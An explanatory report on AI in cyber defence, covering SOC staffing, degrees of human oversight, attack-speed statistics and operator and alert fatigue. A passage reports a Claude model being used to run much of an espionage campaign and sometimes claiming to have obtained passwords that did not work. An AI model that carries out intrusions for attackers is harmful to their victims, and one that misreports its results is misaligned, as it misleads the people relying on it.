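# AI Systems as Cyber Defenders: Attack Speed, Operator Fatigue and Human Oversight

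## Cyber defence as shift work, and what human oversight means in it

Cyber defence is the work of protecting computer networks, and the data on them, from people who try to break in. Much of it is prevention, such as updating software, managing passwords and closing unused connections. Prevention sometimes fails, so many organisations also run a security operations centre (SOC), a team that watches their networks, usually in shifts, and responds to signs of attack. According to *Building a Security Operations Centre (SOC)*, a 2022 guide from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the purpose of a SOC is to limit the damage from attacks that get past preventive measures.

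Cyberattacks come at all hours, some unfold faster than a person can read a warning, and people on watch get tired. Companies, researchers and armed forces have therefore been building AI systems that take over parts of cyber defence, including, in some designs, the decision to act. People disagree about whether these systems should defend networks on their own, whether they should also attack, and what a human supervisor can still do when the systems act in seconds. The disagreement is easier to follow with some knowledge of how a security operations centre (SOC) works.

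### The course of an intrusion

In July 2024, intruders broke into the network of a large US federal agency. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helped with the response, published the timeline in *CISA Shares Lessons Learned from an Incident Response Engagement* (2025).

On 30 June a critical flaw in GeoServer, a program for publishing map data, became public. It let anyone on the internet run commands on an affected machine without logging in. On 11 July the intruders used it to gain their first access to one of the agency's servers. They set up ways to return, including web shells (small scripts that let an outsider send commands through a web page), scanned the internal network for other machines and tried to guess passwords. By 14 July they were running a script on a second machine, a web server, and from there they moved to a database server. Defenders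 call this movement between machines lateral movement. The time from first access to the first such move is the breakout time, which was at most three days in this case.

The agency had endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which watches for suspicious programs, on many of its computers. On 15 July the software produced an alert, a warning of possibly hostile activity, about a tool the intruders had put on the first server. Nobody at the agency noticed it. On 31 July the software produced more alerts, about a suspicious file on the database server, and this time the SOC responded. Its staff had to triage the alerts, which means deciding which are real and which to handle first. They then had to contain the intrusion, which means stopping it from spreading, for example by cutting a computer off the network or disabling an account. The intruders' dwell time, the time they were present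 before the SOC detected them, was 20 days, 16 of them after the first alert.

CISA lists no theft or encryption of data among the intruders' techniques, so they seem to have stopped before either step. In a ransomware attack, intruders typically go on to copy files out of the network, encrypt the originals and demand payment. The defenders then have to remove the intruders' tools, restore systems and lift the emergency restrictions. *Passing the Baton* (Kent, Tuptuk and Becker, 2026) shows how slow this recovery is, citing an average downtime of 3.4 weeks after a ransomware attack in 2024.

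Some of the delay at the federal agency came from arranging access and approval rather than from monitoring. The agency's response plan had no procedure for bringing in outsiders. CISA could not get remote access to the agency's central log system, and a change-control board had to approve CISA's detection software before CISA could install it. Delays in getting permission will also matter when the responder is an AI system.

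### Who is watching

Most of what reaches a SOC comes from software. A security information and event management (SIEM) system is usually at the centre. The NCSC explains that it collects logs from many sources, compares them, checks them against rules and issues alerts for triage. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, an annual survey for the training company SANS Institute, Crowley (2026) asked security staff what triggers a response from their team. The most common answer was alerts from endpoint software (86%), followed by SIEM alerts (78%) and reports from users (77%). Fewer (63%) cited evidence from analysts' own searches.

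Analysts commonly work in tiers. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes a scheme in which tier 1 analysts, often junior, triage alerts and pass anything complex or severe to tier 2 analysts, who investigate in depth and repair the damage. Tier 3 analysts handle major incidents and search for intruders that no alert has revealed. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) assigns containment to tier 2. The tiers are set by custom. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) traces them to practitioners' writing, vendors' documents and job descriptions, and finds no formal standard that prescribes them.

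*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes tier 1 work in the SOC of a large university, based on a fourteen-month field study. Between 10 and 20 student analysts worked there alongside two full-time analysts and two managers. For each alert, an analyst gathered evidence from logs and security tools, decided whether the activity was harmless or needed escalation, and wrote the result in a ticket, the running record of the case. Written procedures covered only part of this work. Analysts also had to know the university's systems and users and which alerts kept coming back, and any software that replaced them would need a way to acquire that knowledge.

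Tiers also affect speed. The first person to see an alert is often the least experienced analyst on shift and, where only tier 2 can authorise containment, may have to wake someone else before anything can be done.

Keeping one seat filled for all 168 hours of the week takes 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for illness or holidays. *How to Setup Up CSIRT and SOC* (2020), a guide from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, allows for absences and puts the requirement at six teams of two on 8-hour shifts. Filling two seats therefore takes twelve extra employees, or six per seat, at an added cost of €480,000 a year in 2020 prices.

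Few teams are that large. Crowley (2025), in *SANS SOC Survey 2025*, found that 79% of SOCs operated around the clock and that the most common answer to how many people a SOC needs was ten full-time equivalents. Ten people fall short of ENISA's twelve, and some of the ten will be engineers, specialists or managers who take no turn on the night watch. A typical round-the-clock SOC therefore probably has one analyst awake at three in the morning, or none of its own. (The respondents were people willing to answer a training company's questionnaire, so 79% may well be too high for organisations in general.)

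The cheaper arrangements ENISA names are working business hours only, keeping someone on call for emergencies, having an existing network operations centre take the first call, or paying an outside company to do the first triage on nights and weekends. Outsourcing is common. In Crowley's 2025 survey, 183 of the 443 respondents who described how they handled alert triage outsourced at least part of it. Multinational organisations can also "follow the sun", passing an incident between teams in different time zones so that each works during its own daytime.

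All of these arrangements except a nine-to-five SOC add handovers, and information gets lost in them. Kent and colleagues interviewed six incident responders about their handovers. One had 30 minutes at the end of a shift to document everything and brief the next team. Another, whose analysts worked 12-hour shifts, pointed out that a note written at 9:00 could be out of date by 9:30. An incident that runs for three days and three nights leaves six handover notes to read, and one interviewee had seen colleagues begin to ignore the older ones. Six interviews are too few to show how often this causes harm, but they do show how it can happen. One manager in the study had moved staff from nights and weekends to the afternoons, when his team was busiest. That is a sensible response to workload, but it leaves the fewest staff on nights and weekends, when an intruder can choose to attack.

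### Playbooks and agents

SOCs have long used automation. Many run security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) software alongside the SIEM, and *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) counts it as standard equipment. SOAR software follows playbooks, which are sequences of steps that someone wrote beforehand. A playbook might specify that when a file matches known malware, the software isolates the computer and opens a ticket. Anyone can read the playbook and know what the software will do. However, a playbook can miss an attack its author did not think of, and a harmless program that happens to fit the rule can trigger it.

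*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI agent as a system with a large language model at its core that plans, uses tools, acts on its surroundings, observes the result and adapts what it does next. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) contrasts agents with older monitoring, which compares fixed streams of data with fixed thresholds. An agent can keep earlier events in memory, widen its search to related users and machines, fetch more logs and begin containment. In the alert of 15 July 2024, a playbook could have isolated the server if its author had foreseen that tool, whereas an agent could in principle have checked where the tool came from, found the connection to the web server and proposed isolating both. Lazer and colleagues note, however, that more autonomy makes an agent's behaviour harder to predict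 and audit.

Other machine defenders, meaning software that chooses and carries out defensive actions without a person approving each one, learn by trial and error in simulated networks, a method called reinforcement learning. A joint report on these defenders by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and Britain's Alan Turing Institute found that researchers had put far more effort into detecting attacks than into acting on them. Its example was HermeticWiper, a program that Russia released on the eve of its 2022 invasion of Ukraine to make Ukrainian computers unusable. Engineers analysed the program and published ways to detect it within hours, but it was still disabling machines at least a month later.

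AI tools of some kind are now common in SOCs. In Crowley's 2026 survey, 79% of the 444 respondents used them, but only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow. These figures cover everything from a chatbot that explains a log entry to an agent that can shut down a server, so they don't show how many SOCs let software act alone.

### Whose network

An action that would be routine on one machine may be an attack on another. The 2024 intruders controlled their tools through a server on the internet, and a defender, human or machine, could deal with such a server in three quite different ways.

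The agency could block all traffic to it at its own firewall. This kind of blocking defends an organisation's own network, so a mistake mainly affects that organisation, which can usually undo it. Even so, CISA warned that some of the addresses it published might also have legitimate uses, and advised organisations to investigate before blocking them.

Alternatively, the defender could break into the server the intruders are using and switch it off, but that means acting in someone else's network. The server may belong to another victim or to a hosting company that knows nothing about the attack, and it may be in another country. Asking the hosting company to disconnect it would achieve much the same result without a break-in, but more slowly.

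A state could also go after the people behind an intrusion and disrupt their computers, whether or not an attack is under way. Both this offensive work and defending one's own systems are cyber-combat roles in the broad sense, which is why people arguing about "AI in cyber combat" are so often discussing different things. CSET and the Turing Institute define autonomous cyber defence more narrowly, as hardening, detection, response and recovery inside the defended network, and exclude offensive action beyond it. An argument for letting software isolate a company's own laptop at night gives very little support to letting it break into someone else's server.

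### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers often describe such contests using a cycle devised by the US Air Force officer John Boyd: observe, orient, decide and act. In a SOC, these steps correspond roughly to the alert, triage, the choice of a response and containment. Boyd argued that the side that completes the cycle faster gains the advantage, because its opponent keeps reacting to a situation that has already changed.

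Human oversight of a machine defender has three degrees, depending on where a person stands in that cycle. With a person in the loop, the software needs approval before it acts. It finds the suspicious file on the database server, recommends disconnecting the server, and waits for an analyst to agree. With a person on the loop, the software disconnects the server at once and notifies the analyst, who monitors its actions and can halt them or order a rollback to the earlier state. A person is out of the loop when nobody can intervene in time, as when the software disables several hundred accounts in a few seconds and the analyst reads about it afterwards.

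Whether humans are on the loop or out of it depends on staffing as much as on software. If a machine defender gives analysts two minutes to cancel each isolation, four analysts at their desks in the afternoon can supervise it. The same setting leaves humans out of the loop at three in the morning if the only analyst is busy with another alert or the on-call engineer is asleep at home.

Published scales of autonomy do not quite capture this. Shahriar and colleagues use four levels: systems that only make recommendations, copilots, systems that need approval at critical points, and systems that work with little or no human intervention. Lazer and colleagues use five. Both scales measure how much a system may do without approval, and neither separately accounts for a person who can still stop it. Shahriar and colleagues note that a level describes the authority designers give a system, not the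 ability of its model, so the same model can run a copilot or an independent agent. In the 274 papers they surveyed, agents built for attack had more autonomy than agents built for defence, which more often had to wait for human approval. These were research prototypes, and operational practice may differ.

People can also exercise control in advance by setting an action envelope, which is the set of actions, targets and conditions for which they authorise a machine to act alone. An envelope might permit isolating any office laptop at any hour but never a hospital's medication server. In the autonomous defence that CSET and the Turing Institute describe, the system stays within authorised bounds, operators can redirect or terminate it, and it keeps logs that people can examine later. All of this depends on someone having foreseen the dangerous cases when drawing up the envelope, a difficulty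 that playbooks share.

### What the evidence has to answer

The speed of attacks does not by itself mean that machines must take over the defence. In the federal agency's case, the intruders took up to three days to reach a second machine and stayed for almost three weeks, and an analyst who read the alert of 15 July could have begun to act that morning. A playbook or an agent might have helped, but so might one more person on shift. CSET and the Turing Institute likewise advised against putting effort into autonomy where speed is not what limits the defence.

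There are three questions here, and each needs its own answer. How fast do attacks move, in ordinary cases as well as the fastest ones? How well do people keep up, at the end of a long shift as well as the start? And how reliable are the AI systems, counting the harm they do when they contain something that was never a threat?

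## How fast attacks move: evidence from incident records

The fastest attacks on record were worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another with nobody directing them. They did not involve AI, and the fastest is more than twenty years old. *Machine Speed is a lie* (Hutchins, 2026) gives the usual figures for three worms, including the Morris worm and SQL Slammer. The Morris worm, released in 1988 by Cornell University student Robert Tappan Morris, infected about a tenth of the internet in under 24 hours. SQL Slammer, in 2003, doubled the number of infected machines every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, one infected computer becomes about 130 after a minute and 18,000 after two. Slammer reached almost every machine it could infect within ten minutes.

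WannaCry, a 2017 worm, encrypted files and demanded payment. Rough estimates of how many computers it reached range from 3 million to 16 million. It encrypted only a couple of hundred thousand of them because Hutchins, a security researcher, triggered its kill switch by registering a web address that the worm checked before encrypting anything.

Attacks have been too fast for human review for decades. The Slammer worm of 2003 initially doubled its infections every 8.5 seconds, and no analyst can approve a response that quickly. Patching was a remedy as well as faster defense, because it protected machines however fast the worm spread. Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw that Slammer used six months before the worm appeared, and for WannaCry's flaw two months before.

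Worms are fast partly because spreading requires few decisions. Stealing particular files or holding a whole company to ransom requires exploring the network and choosing where to go next, which has usually been done by a person at a keyboard.

### Breakout in minutes

The best-known measure of attackers' speed is breakout time. CrowdStrike (2026), which sells endpoint software and a service that hunts for intruders in customers' networks, reported a mean breakout time of 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025. It described this as a 65% increase in speed over the previous year, which implies a 2024 mean of about 48 minutes. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds. In another intrusion, the attackers began copying data out within four minutes of getting in.

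The 27-second and four-minute times are extremes, each from a single intrusion. The mean is more useful, but CrowdStrike announced it without a case count. It excludes intrusions by spies, and those that defenders stopped on the first machine, which have no breakout time. Very slow intrusions also seem to be missing, either because criminals almost never move that slowly or because CrowdStrike sets such cases aside. The intruders at the US federal agency in 2024 took up to three days to reach a second machine, and one three-day case among a hundred would add about 43 minutes to the mean.

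Most figures of this kind come from companies that sell faster defence. Adam Meyers, a senior CrowdStrike executive, drew the commercial conclusion in the same announcement: "Security teams must operate faster than the adversary to win." This commercial interest affects which numbers the companies put in their headlines, but it is no reason to think the 29-minute figure is invented, and these companies see far more intrusions than anyone else does.

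Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reports an even shorter time in *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026). Some criminals specialise in getting into networks and then pass their access to a second group, which may deploy ransomware. The median time between first access and this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

The 22-second figure measures how long it takes the second group to get access, not how long defenders have to save the network. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) explains that the first group now installs the second group's preferred malware during the original infection, instead of selling the access later on an underground market. The second group can then use that access whenever it likes. SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) adds that in many cases the process is automated, so the 22 seconds is often just the time one program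 takes to deliver another.

Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) gives two details that make the 22-second figure less alarming. Such hand-offs appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 4% in 2022. In one case, which began with a fake browser update, about 70 minutes passed before the second group did anything by hand. That group then destroyed the backups and encrypted the servers. Someone who took the first, minor-looking alert seriously would have had over an hour to disconnect one computer. But a SOC can no longer leave a routine malware alert in the queue for most of a working day, as it once could.

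### Nights and weekends

Attackers can also gain time by choosing when to act. *They Come in the Night*, a 2020 analysis by Mandiant (then part of the security company FireEye), covers dozens of ransomware cases from 2017 to 2019. In 76% of them, the attackers launched the ransomware at a weekend, or before 8 a.m. or after 6 p.m. on a weekday. The 2025 *Active Adversary Report* from the security company Sophos put the share launched outside local business hours at 83%.

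These percentages sound like proof that attackers wait for the defenders to go home, but most of the week is outside business hours. Ten hours a day for five days makes 50 hours out of 168, so attackers who paid no attention to the clock would strike outside them 70% of the time. Mandiant's 76% is barely above that, and with only dozens of cases the difference could be chance. The Sophos figure suggests a real preference, though a moderate one. (Both figures are for the launch of the ransomware. The break-in may have come days earlier, at any hour.)

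About three quarters of ransomware launches fall in the hours when a typical security operations center (SOC) has one analyst awake or none, so whether attackers prefer those hours hardly matters for staffing.

### Spies take months

Mandiant's median dwell time, by contrast, rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025, although it was 146 days in 2015, according to SecurityWeek. The figures come from Mandiant's own investigations of targeted attacks during each year, so they cover organisations whose incidents were serious enough to call in outside help.

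Mandiant attributes the rise mainly to espionage and to North Korean IT workers who get jobs at foreign companies under false names. Each kind of case had a median dwell time of 122 days. Intrusions with BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that spies install on network equipment, averaged 393 days. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so by the time they discover such an intrusion, they can no longer find out how the intruder got in.

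Criminals and spies move at different speeds because they profit differently. A ransomware group earns nothing until it has locked the files and announced itself, and every extra hour in the network is another chance of being caught first. A spy's access is worth more the longer it lasts, and moving quickly between machines tends to set off alerts. Spies therefore use the administrative tools already on the network, erase their traces and hide on routers and other devices that cannot run endpoint software. The false IT workers also aim to stay as long as they can, because they are drawing a salary.

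Dwell time is also a poor measure of how well defenders are doing. In 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attackers. If attackers demanded payment after two days instead of five, the median dwell time would fall even though nobody had detected anything sooner.

An automated system that reacts in milliseconds helps little against an intruder who goes unseen for four months, because defenders have too little evidence for it to act on.

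### How soon attackers use a new flaw

Time-to-exploit measures an earlier stage, from the publication of a software flaw (or its fix) to the first known attack that uses it. At the federal agency, the intruders got in eleven days after the flaw became public. Mandiant estimates that the mean fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one in 2024 and minus seven in 2025.

A negative value means that the attack came first. Such an attack, called a zero-day, uses a flaw that the attackers found themselves or bought, so the negative value does not reflect a quick reaction. The average therefore depends on both how often attackers have secret flaws and how fast they start exploiting public ones, and faster patching helps only with the public ones.

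Other collections give very different numbers. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) examines 495 flaws that the vulnerability-data company VulnCheck added to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. The median time from publication to exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. Attackers had used 23% of the flaws on or before the day of publication, down from 29%. About 200 flaws went from publication to exploitation within 31 days, much the same as in 2024 and 2025, although the number of newly published flaws had grown by 45% in six months.

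Rapid7 (2026), another security company, instead measured the time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on the US government's list of exploited flaws, and found a median of 5 days, down from 8.5. A second report from CrowdStrike (2026), published in August, counted only flaws for which somebody had released demonstration attack code. Of the exploitation CrowdStrike observed in the first half of 2026, 88% came within 48 hours of the code's release.

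These results are compatible. Once working attack code is public, attackers try it within a day or two, but they leave many other flaws alone for months. A defender needs to know which kind a new flaw is, and the average delay across both kinds is little help with that.

### The Zero Day Clock

The Zero Day Clock, a website created by Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig, projects that time-to-exploit will fall to one hour in 2027 and eventually to one minute, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* (2026).

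According to its *Methodology*, Zero Day Clock counts the days from a flaw's publication to the first sign of exploitation. It includes only flaws that attackers are confirmed to have used, roughly 1.5% of all flaws, and groups them by the year in their identifier. The median was 771 days for flaws from 2018, 68 days for 2021, half a day for 2024 and zero for 2025. For its projection, the site fits an exponential curve to the yearly medians and extends it.

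Recent flaws have had less time to be exploited. A flaw from 2018 that attackers first used in 2024 is recorded as taking six years to exploit, but a flaw from 2025 that they first use in 2031 won't appear in the data until then. For now, the 2025 group contains only flaws that were exploited quickly.

Suppose, for example, that attackers always exploit 20 of each year's flaws by the day of publication and another 10 in every following year. After eight years they have exploited 100 of a given year's flaws, and the median time from publication to exploitation is three years. After only one year they have exploited 30, 20 of them immediately, so the median is zero even though the attackers' behavior hasn't changed. The table compares the share of immediate exploitation in this invented example, as observed in 2026, with the share that Zero Day Clock published in May 2026.

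| Year of flaw | Exploited by publication day, Zero Day Clock | The same share if attackers never changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 19% | 20% |
| 2019 | 22% | 22% |
| 2020 | 23% | 25% |
| 2021 | 31% | 29% |
| 2022 | 34% | 33% |
| 2023 | 42% | 40% |
| 2024 | 48% | 50% |
| 2025 | 54% | 67% |

The match is close enough that the rise in this share isn't evidence that attacks sped up, but it doesn't prove that they didn't. The clock's medians fell faster than the example's (for 2021, 68 days against a year and a half). The number of recorded exploited flaws per year also rose, from 273 for 2018 to 620 for 2024, because attackers exploited more flaws or more people were keeping records.

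In *Zero Day Clock*, Jericho (2026) criticizes the record-keeping, among other things. Few people tracked exploitation systematically in 2018, so the early figures rest on patchy data. Publication dates in the standard database are also often later than the real disclosure, which can make an ordinary flaw look like a zero-day. The clock counted 320 zero-days for 2024, while VulnDB, the commercial database that Jericho works on, has 89. A gap that large needs explaining, even though Jericho has an interest in defending VulnDB.

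By August 2026, the clock's mean time from a flaw's publication to its exploitation was minus 23 hours for the year. Means for recent years are biased downward because exploits that come years after publication have not happened yet, and this bias can make a mean negative. Gerlach (2026), in *Time to Exploit Went Negative. Your Code Was Never On the Clock*, concedes the bias but wrongly argues that it "cannot manufacture a negative" value. If one flaw is exploited ten days before publication, another on the day and a third three years afterwards, their mean is about a year. Until the third is exploited, only the other two are counted, and their mean is minus five days.

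The one-minute projection deserves no weight. It extends a trend distorted by missing late cases, and some of the underlying dates are accurate only to the day, too coarse to distinguish a minute from an hour. Garrity's finding is more reliable. It uses VulnCheck's data, which is also one of the clock's main sources, but it groups flaws by when their exploitation came to light, which avoids most of the distortion from missing late cases. By that count, about a quarter of exploited flaws are already in use by the day they become public.

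### Attacks that AI runs

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to run an espionage campaign. According to AI Prompt Packs (2026), which summarises the disclosure, the group targeted roughly 30 organisations and AI did 80 to 90% of the work. Anthropic estimated that humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign, and said that the break-ins succeeded in a small number of cases. It also said that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the operators still had to check its results.

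If that is right, the attackers had arranged to step in at a few points and let the AI do the rest. The evidence is one company's account of how its own product was misused, and the victims are not named. The share of work that was automated also doesn't measure how fast the attack moved, because a campaign can be 90% automated and still wait overnight for someone to approve the next step.

The 2026 cases are more detailed and show how many systems a few people can attack. This Life Mag's *Hackers Are Automating Cyberattacks* (2026) describes one that Amazon's security researchers documented. In January and February, Russian-speaking attackers used several commercial AI services to plan and run attacks on more than 600 firewall-protected systems in over 55 countries, or about ten systems a day. They used an ordinary method, scanning for login pages exposed to the internet and trying commonly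 reused passwords. Taking those pages off the public internet would have kept the attackers out, even with their use of AI.

In July, the security company Check Point reported that attackers had used AI at every stage of an intrusion, and that in some cases AI had carried out thousands of commands with less human direction than researchers had seen before, according to Defense One's *AI can now power every stage of a cyberattack*. One developer used an AI coding tool to write about 88,000 lines of a remote-control toolkit in under a week. Check Point first thought a team had spent several months on it. A company executive said this was not yet fully autonomous hacking.

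It is hard to say how common such attacks are. Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI, and it blames most of them on human and systemic failures, even though its parent company sells AI defences and would gain from saying otherwise. But Check Point found that the use of AI was usually discovered through the attackers' mistakes or the AI provider's monitoring rather than the victim's defences, so investigators who see only the victim's network will miss some of it.

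### Is "machine speed" a sales pitch?

Hutchins's objection, published in September 2026, is that attacks were always automated, that language models are slow compared with ordinary code, and that prevention stops fast attacks without any AI.

The worms and the constant automated scanning of everything connected to the internet support the first part. Hutchins also points out that CrowdStrike's mean breakout time was already falling before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. But he concedes that criminals mostly haven't automated the hands-on stage of an intrusion, and he thinks that's because they succeed often enough without it. Anthropic and Check Point report AI being used at that stage. If Hutchins is right, criminals may start automating it once that takes less effort, and researchers told Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) in July that the cost and access barriers were beginning to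 fall. Hutchins's strongest evidence that AI attackers are weak is a model that failed seven times out of ten on an undefended test network, but newer models have done much better.

*Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster*, a post on the flyingpenguin blog, agrees with Hutchins's conclusions but accuses him of cherry-picking his numbers. Hutchins accepts CrowdStrike's breakout time of 29 minutes but rejects its reported 89% rise in activity by "AI-enabled" attackers, though both figures come from the company's own observations. The charge is only partly fair, because breakout time is measured between two recorded events, while the 89% depends on which attackers CrowdStrike labels AI-enabled, and those attackers may carry out many intrusions without AI.

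Hutchins estimates that a leading model would need between 20 seconds and four and a half minutes to triage a text as long as his article. This is probably too high, because he uses the speeds at which models write text, and they read it much faster. Such times would be far too slow against the Slammer worm, but in triage even four and a half minutes would often be faster than a tired analyst with a queue of alerts.

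His argument about what happens after triage is stronger. Everything from the first alert to containment has to happen within the 29 minutes, and in many organisations the SOC can't contain an attack itself. It raises an incident, other departments discuss it, and the process can take days. If containment takes 30 minutes, an average attacker is faster than the defenders even when the SOC triages in a millisecond. The federal agency lost time in the same way.

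The third part of the objection is right about many attacks. Hutchins recommends keeping stored passwords where an intruder on the machine cannot read them, giving every computer a different administrator password, and blocking connections between machines that don't need to communicate. An intruder who finds no usable password and cannot reach another machine never breaks out, so the attack has no breakout time. These measures do less against a spy who reads the traffic passing through a router.

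Hutchins does not want a person to approve every response, either. Some alerts, such as one for a program copying stored passwords out of memory, are so rarely false that he would have the software disconnect the computer and lock the account immediately. He argues that anyone can reconnect a laptop later, but "you can't un-ransom a network". Such a machine defender can take only a narrow set of actions, and most endpoint software can already take them without a language model.

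## What long watches do to operators: surveys and field studies

The best-known measurements of fatigue in cyber operators come from the US National Security Agency (NSA), where researchers Celeste Lyn Paul and Josiah Dykstra surveyed staff who carry out tactical cyber operations. These are planned, hands-on tasks meant to have a particular effect on a network, such as attacking it to test its defences. This work differs from watching a queue of alerts in a SOC, but it is close to what people mean by cyber combat.

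In *Cyber Operations Stress Survey (COSS)*, Dykstra and Paul (2018) had operators fill in half of a short form just before an operation and the other half straight after it. Over three to five weeks at each of four NSA sites, 126 operators completed 361 forms. The operations lasted 5.1 hours on average. Because each form includes a starting value, tiredness from a bad night's sleep is not counted as an effect of the operation.

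The form uses the Samn-Perelli scale for fatigue, which the US Air Force developed to rate pilots' tiredness before a flight. The scale has seven descriptions, from "fully alert, wide awake" to "exhausted, unable to function effectively", which Dykstra and Paul spread over 20 points. The other ratings come from the NASA Task Load Index, a widely used questionnaire on mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and the person's own performance. Operators rated their frustration before and after the operation, and the other five only after it.

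### A little tired

Average fatigue rose from 6.19 to 9.47 on a 20-point scale, and frustration from 6.57 to 9.02, according to the slides of Paul and Dykstra's talk *Understanding Cognitive Stress in Tactical Cyber Operations*. The researchers summarise these increases as 16% and 12%, which are percentages of the full scale. eWeek's *NSA Research Looks at How Stress Impacts Cyber-Security Operations* (2018) reported that operators were 16% more fatigued than before, but relative to their starting levels, fatigue rose 53% and frustration 37%. The descriptions on the form are easier to interpret than these percentages. The average operator went from roughly "okay, somewhat fresh" to roughly "a little tired, less than fresh".

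The slides also state that fatigue and frustration begin to compound after five hours, but the surveys don't establish this. Both rose by about 10% more in operations longer than five hours than in shorter ones, but a steady rise in fatigue could produce the same difference. Fatigue rose by an average of 0.64 points an hour, and given how much the operations varied in length, the long ones probably lasted about three hours more than the short ones. At a steady rate, that would put the two groups about 2 points apart, which is 10% of the scale. Five hours is also close to the average length of an operation, so it was a natural place to split the data. The surveys support keeping operations short, but they don't identify a safe limit.

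There was no comparison group either. Five hours of almost any demanding office work would probably leave people a little tired.

The surveys cannot show how many errors tired operators make, because the operators rated their own performance. They gave themselves 14.2 out of 20 on average. The ratings had almost no relation to how demanding, rushed or effortful the operation had been, and fell only when frustration rose. One explanation, given in the slides, is that operators always "pull through". Another is that people don't like to report failure in a job where it is unacceptable, and Dykstra and Paul suspect that this affected the answers. The abstract of *Understanding Operator Fatigue, Frustration, and Cognitive Workload in Tactical Cybersecurity Operations* (Paul and Dykstra, 2017) says that the strain leads to errors and worse performance, which is plausible, but these ratings do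 not show it.

### Alarms that are correct and harmless

SOC analysts complain more about alarms that turn out to involve no threat than about long operations. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and interviewed 21 in seven SOCs. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools frequently raised false alarms and two disagreed. The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate, and the researchers concluded that most of the alarms included in that figure were not software errors.

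Another interviewee called these alarms benign triggers, meaning that the software correctly detects what it was designed to detect, but the activity is legitimate. One SOC had a customer that sold a product called a drop table, apparently a folding side table. "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes data, so every sale set off an alarm for an attack on the database. Analysts could not switch the rule off, because a real attacker might use the same words. At another SOC, the team investigated a flood of unusual traffic and found that it came from a new security tool that nobody had told them about.

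The analysts needed to know what the customer sold and what colleagues had installed, and a more sensitive detector would not have helped in either case. One email would have prevented the second problem. Commercial pressure also adds alarms. Some interviewees at companies that monitor other organisations' networks said analysts pass doubtful alarms on to customers because they fear looking incompetent or incurring fines.

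Alahmadi and colleagues begin with the 2013 break-in at the US retailer Target, in which attackers stole customers' card details. A newly installed detection tool flagged the malware. Target's SOC in Bangalore passed the alert to the one in Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had turned that function off. The researchers say this is common, because SOCs that see many false alarms don't trust software to act on them without disrupting the business.

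### How many alerts?

The most quoted figures come from Vectra AI's *2023 State of Threat Detection*, a survey of 2,000 security analysts at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. The analysts reported that their teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, that they could not deal with 67% of them, and that 83% were false. Vectra AI, which commissioned the survey, sells software that it says produces fewer and better alerts. The figures are analysts' estimates, and the last two are hard to reconcile, because analysts cannot know that an alert is false without investigating it.

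In Vectra AI's later survey, the average fell from 3,832 alerts a day in 2024 to 2,992 in 2025, with 63% still unaddressed, but the hours spent on triage did not fall, according to Techzine. Taken at face value, the two surveys imply that teams dealt with about 1,480 alerts a day in 2023 and 1,110 in 2025. Either each remaining alert takes longer or the estimates are too rough to compare. The respondents also differed, as Vectra AI (2026) included SOC leaders and people who make purchasing decisions. In any case, the number of alerts is a poor measure of workload.

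In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) counted alerts in a SOC's logs instead of surveying people. The SOC protects a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, and its network monitor produced 115 million alerts in four years, or about 79,000 a day. Only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks, according to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*.

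If one alert in 10,000 is real, a filter that keeps every real alert and discards 99% of the false ones still leaves about 100 false alerts for each real one. People are bad at watching for rare events, and they get worse as a watch goes on. Psychologists have measured this decline, called the vigilance decrement, in laboratories.

### Burnout, turnover and nights

In Vectra AI's 2023 survey, 67% of analysts were considering leaving their jobs or were already leaving. Their reasons included spending too much time on poor alerts (39%), constant stress (35%), leaders who did not understand security (35%), burnout (34%) and boredom (32%). But many people who think about leaving a job stay in it. Also, 74% of all respondents said the job matched their expectations.

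In Crowley's 2026 survey, 59% of security leaders thought that management paid close attention to hiring and keeping SOC staff, but only 32% of practitioners agreed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Staffing Is Top SOC Challenge Even as AI Proliferates, Says SANS* reports that practitioners most often named a lack of skilled staff as their main challenge, though only 14% chose it. For the third year running, their top reason for staying in a job was meaningful work, followed by career progression and training, according to Help Net Security's *The SOC’s visibility gap comes down to staffing*.

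SANS Institute's *SANS 2026 SOC Survey* (2026), the full report on Crowley's survey, argues that a SOC that neglects its staff gets worse at detecting attacks because it cannot build up knowledge or turn junior analysts into senior ones. This makes sense given what Alahmadi and colleagues found, since an analyst who leaves takes along knowledge such as which customer sells drop tables, and the replacement has to investigate the same harmless alarms again. However, the survey measured opinions about management, not missed attacks.

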